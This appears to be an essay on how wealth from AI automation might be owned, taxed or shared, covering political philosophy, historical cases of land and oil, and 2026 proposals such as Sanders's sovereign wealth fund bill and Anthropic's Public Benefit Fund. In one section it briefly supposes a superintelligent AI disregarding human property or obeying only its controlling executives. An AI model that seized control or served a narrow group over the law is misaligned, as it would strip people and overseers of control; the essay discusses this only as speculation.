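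John Rawls distinguished two ways a society can be stable. The first, which he called a modus vivendi, is like a treaty that two hostile states may keep only because each would lose too much by breaking it. Rawls thought this arrangement would fail once one side grew strong enough. The second, which he called stability for the right reasons, exists when people who grow up in a society come to see its rules as fair and keep them even when they could gain by cheating. This is partly a claim about which kind of stability is worth having, so an heir protected by robot guards has stability, but not the kind Rawls wanted.

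The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, by contrast, explained the spread of voting in nineteenth-century Europe by the threat of revolution. A simple version of their reasoning goes like this. Owners receive a share *θ* of all income and everyone else receives 1 − *θ*. A revolution succeeds with probability *π* and destroys a share *μ* of income, and failed rebels end up with nothing. Revolting then pays if

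*π*(1 − *μ*) > 1 − *θ*

Suppose owners receive 40% of income, and a revolution would destroy 30% of all income and have a one in two chance of success. Rebels could expect 35% of income, less than the 60% they already have, so they have no reason to revolt. If automation raises the owners' share to 95%, the same rebels would give up only 5% for an expected 35%, and owners would have to hand over another 30% of all income to prevent a revolt. But if robots guard the plants and the chance of success falls to one in twenty, rebels could expect only 3.5%, less than the 5% they have, and owners needn't hand over anything.

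Acemoglu and Robinson also noticed that an elite afraid of revolt can't easily keep the peace by promising to share its wealth, because it has little reason to keep paying once the unrest ends. Giving people the vote made the promise more believable, since voters could then set taxes themselves. This suggests that the time to secure a share of machine-made wealth is while people can still threaten unrest.

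Belief and force are hard to separate, because power has always needed legitimacy, at least among the people who carry the weapons. Hume observed in an essay on government that "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion", since the governed always outnumber them. A tyrant can frighten his subjects with soldiers, but somebody has to persuade the soldiers. Robot guards don't need to be persuaded. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, similarly argues that with AI soldiers, far fewer people have to go along with an order.

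### When owners stop needing anyone

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho develops the second account in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), which describes a worst case, not a forecast. European elites once shared wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and interrupted production. They also had good reason to pay for schools and hospitals, since they needed healthy, skilled workers. Human-level AI with capable robots could remove all these reasons at once.

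Carvalho thinks the result could be worse than feudalism. A feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and people to grow the food, and owed them protection in return, but the owner of an automated estate needs none of these people. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays taxes on the profits and wages, and spends what is left on food, clothes and gardeners. If the factory instead makes robots that farm the family's land and clean its house, there are no sales or wages to tax.

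This story has a gap. If rich families withdrew from the economy, everyone else could go on working for each other, much as they do now. They would be badly off only if the rich took the land, energy and minerals with them, or if cheap machine output had already destroyed the old trades. So the danger comes less from the families' independence than from their control over things other people need, which is the worry behind Locke's proviso.

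Governments would also lose a reason to listen to their citizens, because rulers who need taxes have to put up with demands from the people who pay them. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to collapse just as demand for welfare rises, so the state would have to make a deal with AI companies to tax them instead. The companies would then have a say in how the money is spent. Carvalho also cites research on China by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases helped suppress unrest. This is some evidence that AI makes a successful revolt less likely, though the unrest in those towns fell far short of a revolution.

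In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion from the behavior of oil states. They argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. An AI economy weakens both reasons. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have less reason to fund schools, because educating children would no longer increase its revenue. A country that paid for schools anyway might fall behind one that spent the money on data centers.

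They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If tax revenue in rich countries starts to come mostly from a few AI companies, their governments will face incentives more like Saudi Arabia's.

Both arguments are about incentives, but people in power don't act only on incentives. Drago and Laine accept that states came to care more about their citizens partly because of Enlightenment ideas and partly because they could afford to. AI should make help much cheaper. If a very small tax could support everyone, as Mowshowitz argued, even weak sympathy or a slight fear of disorder might be enough to make the elite pay it. The elite would then decide how much to give, and could stop giving.

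### French dues and Irish farms

In the summer of 1789, French peasants attacked manor houses and burned the records of what they owed. On the night of August 4, nobles in the National Assembly renounced their privileges, and within a week the Assembly had declared the feudal system abolished. But the Assembly ended only some dues immediately, mainly those that came from serfdom. To end the rest, peasants had to pay their lords 20 times the annual amount for dues owed in money and 25 times for dues owed in grain.

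Most peasants didn't pay. In August 1792 the Assembly canceled the remaining dues unless the lord could produce the original document showing that they were owed in return for a grant of land. In July 1793 its successor, the Convention, abolished them all without compensation and ordered the documents burned. Lords who had stayed in France generally kept the land they owned outright, while the state confiscated and sold the estates of many who had fled.

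People had resented the dues for centuries, so resentment alone can't explain why they ended in 1789. The power account explains the timing better, because by then the crown could no longer rely on its troops. But it can't easily explain why peasants and deputies destroyed the dues and spared most other property. We need their beliefs to explain that. They saw rent as the price of using someone's land, but many feudal dues as the remains of an old abuse. The law of 1792 even applied a test that Nozick might have accepted, based on whether the lord's claim had started with a fair exchange.

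The comparison with AI is weakest on the peasants' leverage. The peasants grew the grain, so they could deprive a lord of his income by keeping it. The patients don't make the medicine, so they can only refuse to buy it, and they would suffer much more from that than the heir would.

Irish landlords lost their land on far better terms. Many Irish people thought the landlords' titles went back to conquest and confiscation. From 1879, tenants organized by the Land League withheld rents and shunned anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. Parliament set up courts to fix fair rents in 1881 and later lent tenants the money to buy their farms. The Ashbourne Act of 1885 provided £5 million for these loans. The Wyndham Act of 1903 went much further and paid landlords a 12% bonus for selling. The share of Irish farmers who owned their farms rose from about 3% in 1870 to about 97% by 1929.

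The terms explain why nearly everyone accepted them. Suppose a tenant paid £20 a year in rent and the farm sold for 22 times that, or £440. Under the 1903 act the tenant repaid 3.25% of the price each year for 68½ years, which comes to £14.30 a year, so buying was cheaper than renting. The landlord received £440 plus a bonus of about £53. Invested at 4%, the total would bring in nearly £20 a year, and he would not have to collect it from angry tenants.

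Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that only total war, revolution, state collapse and plague have ever reduced it by much. The transfer of Irish land doesn't fit that conclusion well. There was plenty of unrest and some violence, but most of the transfer before the First World War took place under ordinary laws, and the owners were paid.

The same deal would probably not work as well for the medicine plant. On the terms of 1903, buying the plant for 1,000 units would cost 32.5 a year, and the public would keep the other 67.5 of the plant's income. But Britain could offer such terms because it borrowed at under 3%, while land at that price yielded about 4.5%. Where capital earns 10%, lenders would presumably want about 10% too, so the interest on 1,000 units would be 100 a year, which is everything the plant makes. A full-price purchase would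 leave the heir as rich as before and the patients no richer, though they would control the plant.

### Estates and oil wells

British landowners are the best evidence that people can keep an inherited fortune for a very long time without a good explanation of what they did to earn it. In the 1870s, about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. By 1928 all adults had the vote, so the majority had the legal power to take these estates, but it never did. Guy Shrubsole, who investigates landownership, estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. In 2016 the 25-year-old Hugh Grosvenor became Duke of Westminster and heir to a family fortune of around £9 billion, most of it in trusts that kept the inheritance tax low.

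Voters still acted against the landowners through Parliament, however. Parliament introduced a modern estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8%, then raised it to 40% in 1919 and 80% by 1949. Many families sold land, and others gave it to their children early or put it in trust. Parliament also took away the House of Lords' power to veto laws in 1911.

Neither account explains this very well. The majority had power, at least on paper, and it isn't obvious that people in 1950 thought dukes had earned their estates. They may have valued secure ownership in general, as Hume would expect, or just had more urgent things to vote about. It probably helped that land was becoming less important. Cheap imported grain had cut farm rents from the 1870s, and industry soon dwarfed agriculture, so voters who ignored the dukes were ignoring a shrinking part of the economy. Owners of AI capital couldn't count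 on being ignored in the same way, because their share of the economy would be growing.

Oil states come closest to an economy that runs without its people's labor. Contracts there have given owners little protection unless backed by force. American companies owned the concession to pump Saudi oil, and the Saudi government bought them out in stages between 1973 and 1980. The companies could hardly refuse, because the wells were on Saudi territory.

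How the rulers then treated everybody else matters more here. *The Intelligence Curse* takes a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s.

| Country | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 2010 |
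|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Oman's sultan built public services quickly, while in Equatorial Guinea the president's small circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers believe they face, and Oman's sultan spent his first years fighting a rebellion in the south. On this explanation, Omanis got clinics because some of them had threatened his rule. That supports the power account, and it suggests that people who could never threaten a well-defended AI company might get little from it. Still, two countries are a small sample, and a different sultan might have spent the money on himself.

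Norway is the hopeful case, with an oil fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI works the same way, the quality of a country's institutions when the money arrives will matter a great deal.

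Drago and Laine expect full automation to be worse than even Equatorial Guinea, because that country's president still needs foreign customers for the oil and human soldiers, who might change sides. Oil also runs out, which gives a prudent ruler some reason to educate people for whatever comes next.

### Distrust without revolt

In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs report experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces more jobs than it creates, and others read about one in which it creates more than it replaces. In both countries, those who read about net job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved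 in politics about AI.

ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports that the effect in the United Kingdom was "very large" and that Americans showed the same pattern. By one common convention, "very large" means a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations, which would put the average person in one group above nearly nine in ten people in the other. A short text is unlikely to change anyone's lasting trust in democracy by that much. Participants were more likely reporting how they would feel in the future they had just read about. The experiments also compared two opposite futures, so part of the gap may come from the cheerful one making people more trusting.

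The team also analyzed a 2021 survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI mostly destroys jobs were less satisfied with democracy, even after the researchers controlled for political views and attitudes to technology. On average, respondents leaned only slightly toward thinking that AI mostly destroys jobs, with a score of 3.16 on a five-point scale. According to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the researchers did not study why the belief has this effect.

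These results only partly support Piketty's account. People do seem to lose trust in a system that lets machines replace them. But they lose trust in democracy, which is the main peaceful means of taxing the owners, and they respond by participating in it less. Such citizens would pose little threat to an heir who wanted to keep the medicine plant.

People may also direct their resentment at immigrants instead of property owners. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that 37.5% of respondents expected AI to do broad economic harm, with lower wages, fewer jobs and benefits only for firms. Another 33.5% thought it would complement workers' skills, and the rest were skeptical or unsure. The pessimists were more in favor of taxing and regulating AI, but they also wanted tighter limits on immigration. A politician could therefore win their votes by promising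 to restrict immigration while leaving the ownership of shares unchanged.

### Transfers to people who don't work

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho say they think arguments like Carvalho's may be too fatalistic. They point out that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor the market hardly values, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. These groups couldn't halt the economy by striking, yet the payments have continued for generations.

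They explain how a self-enforcing rule could keep this going. Suppose each of a hundred rich people owes 5 units of tax, and anyone who cheats has a 50% chance of being fined 20. Cheating saves 5 but costs 10 on average, so they all pay. Their taxes fund the courts that collect the fines, and anyone who stopped supporting the courts would also face a fine, so the rule can last even if the rich neither care about the poor nor fear them.

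But it would be equally stable for the hundred to pay only for courts and guards and give the poor nothing. The rule explains why rich people keep paying once everyone expects it, but not why they would settle on a generous tax in the first place. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could upset such an arrangement, and they understand why people would want a stronger guarantee, such as direct control of some capital.

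A defender of the power account can also say that pensioners have some power. They vote in large numbers, most workers have parents, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day. Many also paid into the system for decades and believe they earned their pensions, so the largest of these transfers rests on the idea of earning, which full automation would undermine. People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better example for Trammell and Ho. Many never paid in and could never threaten anyone, and rich countries support them anyway, though often not generously.

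These transfers show that a society can support people for decades without getting any work from them. But they don't show that it would do so if almost everyone were in that position, because until now a large working majority has always paid for the support and could imagine needing it.

### Would anyone honor today's shares?

So far the owners have been secure as long as other people couldn't overthrow them. Some investors even expect their AI shares to make them rich for as long as civilization lasts, perhaps rich enough to own other solar systems. Drago and Laine fear that if AI can do everything a talented person can, nobody will be able to rise from nothing, and the wealth ranking of the last years before full automation could become permanent. Someone might then owe their status to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI, much as a noble family owed its status to an ancestor who fought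 at Bosworth.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to an earlier version of this argument by listing ways the ranking might not last. AI could kill everyone, or take over so completely that ownership loses its meaning. Rich people could divide their fortunes among thousands of children. Saving could also create new gaps unrelated to old money. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, a person who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million the year after, while a neighbor who spent it all would still have $50,000.

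Alexander also doubts that inequality in space would feel much like inequality on Earth. There are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, or roughly 130 million stars per billionaire, and the billionaires would need other people to settle there. Alexander finds it quite likely that voters who reject wealth taxes today, while they think the economy needs capitalists, will feel less generous toward immortal plutocrats who do nothing. This is Piketty's account again, and it assumes that votes still count.

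Skeptics think shares would be worth little after the arrival of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, whether things went badly or well. Property titles are entries in government records that matter only because a state enforces them. The Aztecs had a great deal of gold and lost it to Spaniards with better weapons, and a superintelligent AI would have even less reason to respect a record of who owns shares if it had other goals. Several such AIs might respect only each other's holdings, which is close to Filan's objection to Assadi. If the AI did obey someone, it would probably be the few executives or officials who controlled it, and a chief executive with an army of obedient machines might ignore a board's vote for dismissal. An AI that cared about everyone would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was switched on.

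People who take the shares more seriously answer that the change may be less abrupt. AI companies currently try to make their systems follow published rules, including obeying the law. If they succeed, the first superintelligent systems would start out inside existing institutions, and the rich people who run the companies would want those institutions to continue. Even a small group that seized control would need some way to divide the gains, and shareholdings are an obvious one because everybody can look them up. Skeptics reply, fairly convincingly, that people who had just taken over the world together would more naturally divide it among themselves than give most of it to outsiders who happened to own stock.

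Another defense draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith's study of animal contests in which each side can fight or back down. Suppose two animals want a territory worth 10, and losing a fight is worth −30. If both always fight, each wins half the time and gets (10 − 30)/2 = −10 on average. If both fight only when they arrived first, they never fight each other, and each gets 5 on average. Among animals that follow this rule, one that always fights averages 0 and one that always backs down averages 2.5, so neither does better by breaking it. Respect for ownership can therefore arise without any justification, among creatures that have no idea of desert.

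The result depends on fights being harmful to both sides. An AI that always won without being harmed would get 10 from every contest by ignoring the rule and only 5 by following it. It would have a reason to spare human property only if taking it made other AIs worry about their own, which Assadi hopes it would.

Much of this depends on whom the machines obey. Alexander suggests that governments check whether AI companies instruct their models to side with the company or the state when the two conflict. If the system that guards the medicine plant follows the courts, voters and judges decide what the heir's title is worth. If it follows the company that trained it, the heir may need the company's permission, just as the patients need the heir's.

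## Which forms of ownership would be easier to defend?

Patients could receive money from the medicine plant and still have no say in what it makes. Trammell and Ho therefore sort plans for sharing machine-made wealth by how much control over capital each one gives citizens. Their scale runs from owners giving away whatever they choose to every citizen personally holding some capital.

### From gifts to shares

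Private giving leaves the heir in charge of both the plant and the money. The heir could send patients 50 of the 100 units every year and stop at any time. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this. A public pledge is a little firmer. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, AI companies would promise to give away a share of their future AI profits. Furendal expects this to remain an empty promise, since companies such as OpenAI have already retreated from their early ideals.

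Under a basic income, the state taxes owners and pays everyone cash. Citizens influence the machines only by electing politicians who tax and regulate companies. The next legislature can cut the payments, and a company may avoid the tax by moving abroad. Free food, housing and other public services give people no more control over the machines than cash does, and less choice about what they consume.

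A public wealth fund that owns shares in a company gives the state votes and a right to dividends, even if the company moves. But the government can change how the income is used. Norway's oil fund helps pay for public services, while Alaska's pays residents a dividend. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend but left the fund's capital intact.

Under "universal basic capital", citizens get shares of their own, with the votes and dividends that go with them. The main danger is that people sell their shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many soon sold them for very little. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling shares to pay for an emergency.

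Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme version of the idea, in which each citizen also gets a device that can direct, shut down or destroy some of the equipment. People could then switch off machines much as workers go on strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this sounds cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly.

The scale is approximate. A democratic fund that votes aggressively may give citizens more control than they would have as millions of small shareholders who never vote.

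Trammell and Ho suggest that if the state handed out cash and let people buy their own shares, many would save too little, and they couldn't invest as cheaply as a large fund can. Their most interesting reason for handing out shares instead is that concentrated ownership can harm everybody. A patient who sells a share to the heir gets the whole price, but if the heir becomes too powerful, all the other patients are harmed too. Each patient may therefore sell even when they'd all be better off if nobody did.

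### Sanders's bill

The most detailed current proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose the stock transfer that did well in polls. He announced it on June 18, 2026, in the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the bill covers companies with gross receipts above $200 million from AI, which includes data centers, advanced robotics and models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. One that failed to hand over its stock would owe a $1 million penalty as well as the stock, which would hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

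Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would use the fund's votes to block decisions they thought harmful, such as ones that could cause widespread job loss.

Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give about 340 million Americans just over $1,000 each. But the fund couldn't sell its stock. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he expects the money to come from dividends, although he acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable yet. If the companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

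A fund could also own half of a company's stock without holding half the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by Anthropic's founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits. A separate trust elects most of the board. Unless a new law changed this arrangement, a fund with half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares would have only about 25% of the general vote. Other large owners already have income without control. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic through shares that carry no general vote.

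Roll Call wrote in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic

President Trump has also talked about a public share. In June he told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies, and that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a kind of partner. He didn't say how large the pieces would be, who would hold them or whether the companies would be paid. His executive order of February 2025 had called for a national wealth fund, and the government has since acquired stakes in companies that make steel, chips and other goods. But as Leddy reports, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one.

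OpenAI's 2026 plan, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no shares. But Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "not enthusiastic" about giving up half the stock. Sanders wants the public to be able to stop harmful projects, while a fund like OpenAI's could give people money without giving them that power.

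In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 18, 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the company's value rose from a baseline of 1,000 to 1,500 and the board added 2%, the fund's stake would grow from 5%, worth 50, to 7%, worth 105. The fund might donate to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, but it is not allowed to use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

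Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that stockholders still had to approve the plan and that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges together total roughly 20% of its shares. The founders have separately committed to donate 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

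Despite its name, the fund is much closer to private giving than to a public wealth fund. Anthropic will own it, and no citizen will have a vote in it or a right to its money. It is also small compared with Sanders's plan. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May funding round (Anthropic, 2026), 5% of the company is worth about $48 billion, or a one-time sum of roughly $140 for each American. Still, shares are a more definite commitment than a promise about future profits, and their value will grow if the company does.

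### Political control, investment and oil

DeHaven objects that a government can't regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. The government already buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that owning a share would give it a reason to make sure they never fail. The bill bans bailouts from the fund, but Congress could help the companies in other ways, such as generous contracts or weak safety rules. If a new safety rule cut the companies' value by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and voters might notice smaller dividends.

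This conflict of interest already exists to some extent, because the federal government collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. Owning half the stock would make it much larger. Nonvoting shares would at least keep commissioners from running the companies, but the public would not get the control that Sanders wants.

According to The Center Square, analysts expect the bill to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. The bill's rules against moving to avoid the tax can't stop someone from starting the next company in another country. Newsday reports that any new AI company that grows large enough would also have to pay, so the tax is less of a one-time measure than it sounds. A company with $201 million in AI receipts would lose half its stock, while one with $199 million would lose none.

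The risky venture from earlier sections costs 10 units and makes an average profit of 5. If the public takes half of every successful company, founders lose 2.5 on average and have no reason to start one. If a public fund instead pays 5 units at the start for half the shares, the founder and the fund each make an average profit of 2.5. A fund that buys its shares therefore discourages new investment much less than one that takes them, though the state has to fund the purchase.

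Supporters of public funds often point to Norway and Alaska, but DeHaven replies that those governments already owned the resources that paid for their funds. An oil field also stays where it is, and nobody had to invent it. Sanders answers that AI comes from the collective knowledge of humanity, so it is partly a public resource too. His argument depends on whether online writing is jointly owned or merely unowned, which is disputed. The comparison with oil fits best where AI companies earn economic rent from things like land and energy, and worst where they are still taking risks on new ideas. The comparison doesn't matter for a fund that buys its shares at the market price, since a buyer doesn't need to have owned any of the company before.

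### Four arrangements compared

Suppose a light tax takes 10 of the medicine plant's 100 units each year and a heavy tax takes 50. A public fund that owns half the shares also gets 50. If those shares are instead granted to citizens in small parts, the citizens together get 50. The heavy tax, the fund and the grants of shares therefore take the same amount from the heir, but they differ in who controls the plant.

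| Arrangement | Locke's limits | Desert | Investment | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership, light taxes | Meets the weaker versions | Generous to heirs | Best | Weak |
| Private ownership, heavy taxes | Good | Best, if heirs pay more than founders | Worst, unless the state reinvests | Weak |
| Public fund | Good | Poor, if it takes shares from everyone alike | Good, if it buys shares and reinvests | Fair |
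| Individual capital grants | Best | Fair while people can work | Depends on what people do with the shares | Good, if people keep them |

The light tax can satisfy Locke's duty of charity if 10 units pay for everyone in desperate need. It may also satisfy Nozick's undemanding version of Locke's proviso. A libertarian who follows Nozick would say that any higher tax wrongs the heir. An egalitarian would object that the early owners took resources to which everyone had an equal claim, and might find even 50 units too little. Grants fit the proviso best, because Locke wanted takers to leave others something they could use to support themselves. When nobody can live by working the land, a share in a machine is a closer substitute for good land than a monthly payment is.

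A desert theorist could agree that the heir deserves nothing and still oppose Sanders's levy on all shares, because it takes the same fraction from the heir, a founder who spent ten years building the plant, and a nurse who put part of her salary into an index fund. A tax could distinguish between them, taking 80% from the heir and 20% from the founder, for example. The citizens who receive the levy money haven't earned it either, though grants could give young people a more equal start while there are still jobs to compete for. Egalitarians don't require recipients to have earned their share, and libertarians require only that owners acquired their property fairly.

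**Investment.** A light tax leaves owners with the most to reinvest and the best reason to do so. A heavy tax slows growth unless the state reinvests the money, as a public fund could. The effect of individual grants is harder to predict because it depends on how much of their dividends people save. If they spend everything, investment falls about as much as it would under a tax that pays for a basic income, but if they save some, it may fall less. Libertarians tend to expect officials to invest badly. Egalitarians may accept slower growth in return for wider ownership, and Furendal adds that voters should be able to decide how fast AI develops.

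**Durability.** Both taxes leave the heir with all the votes in the plant and plenty of money to spend on politics. The heir has more reason to fight the heavy tax, since the light one may be too small to be worth a campaign. A fund doesn't need lawmakers to renew a tax every year, but whoever controls the government can redirect its income. Grants create millions of owners who would resent losing their shares, provided they haven't sold them. As Meade's account of property-owning democracy suggests, the grants would also have to be repeated for every generation. A libertarian would trust a settlement only if owners had agreed to it, while an egalitarian would worry more about owners powerful enough to end it.

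Dividends may also last longer than welfare payments, because a citizen who receives one looks more like an owner collecting their own income than someone living off productive companies. Furendal observes that many people regard taxes as taking what is theirs. Seeing citizens as owners could help a fund politically, but it won't persuade investors whose shares the state took to create the fund.

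How to weigh these tests depends on how much work people still do. While most people earn wages, private ownership with high taxes on inheritance and rent is easiest to defend, because it lets people keep more of what they built or saved for. As wages approach zero, very few people have earned anything they could lose, and independence from the owners matters more. Giving every citizen shares then becomes easier to defend than relying on taxes, preferably with limits on how quickly people can sell the shares.

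### Furendal's case from concentrated power

Furendal considers several arguments for collective ownership of AI and finds that most, including the data commons argument, don't require it. If automation leaves the welfare state short of money, the state can tax capital. The argument that citizens should have a say in how companies develop AI gives stronger support for collective ownership, since nobody elected the managers, but voters already have some influence through regulation.

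Taxes and regulation work only if governments are strong enough to enforce them. Large companies lobby for laws that suit them, and politicians may never propose a tax that could drive a company abroad. If AI companies become too powerful, they could undermine the rules meant to control them. Furendal therefore concludes that the strongest case for collective ownership rests on the danger that private owners will gain enough economic and political power to threaten justice and democracy.

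This argument is more convincing than the claim that citizens have somehow earned the companies' profits. It explains why a 50-unit payment from the heir might not be enough, and it applies even to a founder who deserves every share. But a company that can defeat a tax can probably defeat a share transfer too, so the argument gives governments a reason to act while they still can. A transfer has to pass only once, while opponents of a tax can try to repeal it every year.

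The argument more clearly supports dividing power than giving it to the state. Furendal warns that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership in a country without real democracy. A president who commands the army and also controls the fund's commissioners could be more dangerous than the heir. Creating several competing funds, giving shares to individual citizens, or breaking up the largest companies would also reduce the heir's power without giving it all to one government.

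None of these remedies helps people everywhere. Furendal notes that worker cooperatives would do nothing for people who had already lost their jobs to AI, and that nationalizing Silicon Valley's largest companies would leave most of the world with no influence over them. A patient in Kenya may depend on the medicine plant as much as a patient in Ohio but would have no vote in an American fund. Sanders's bill, OpenAI's plan and Trump's remarks all concern a stake for Americans or citizens. Anthropic's fund could pay people abroad, but those payments would only be gifts.
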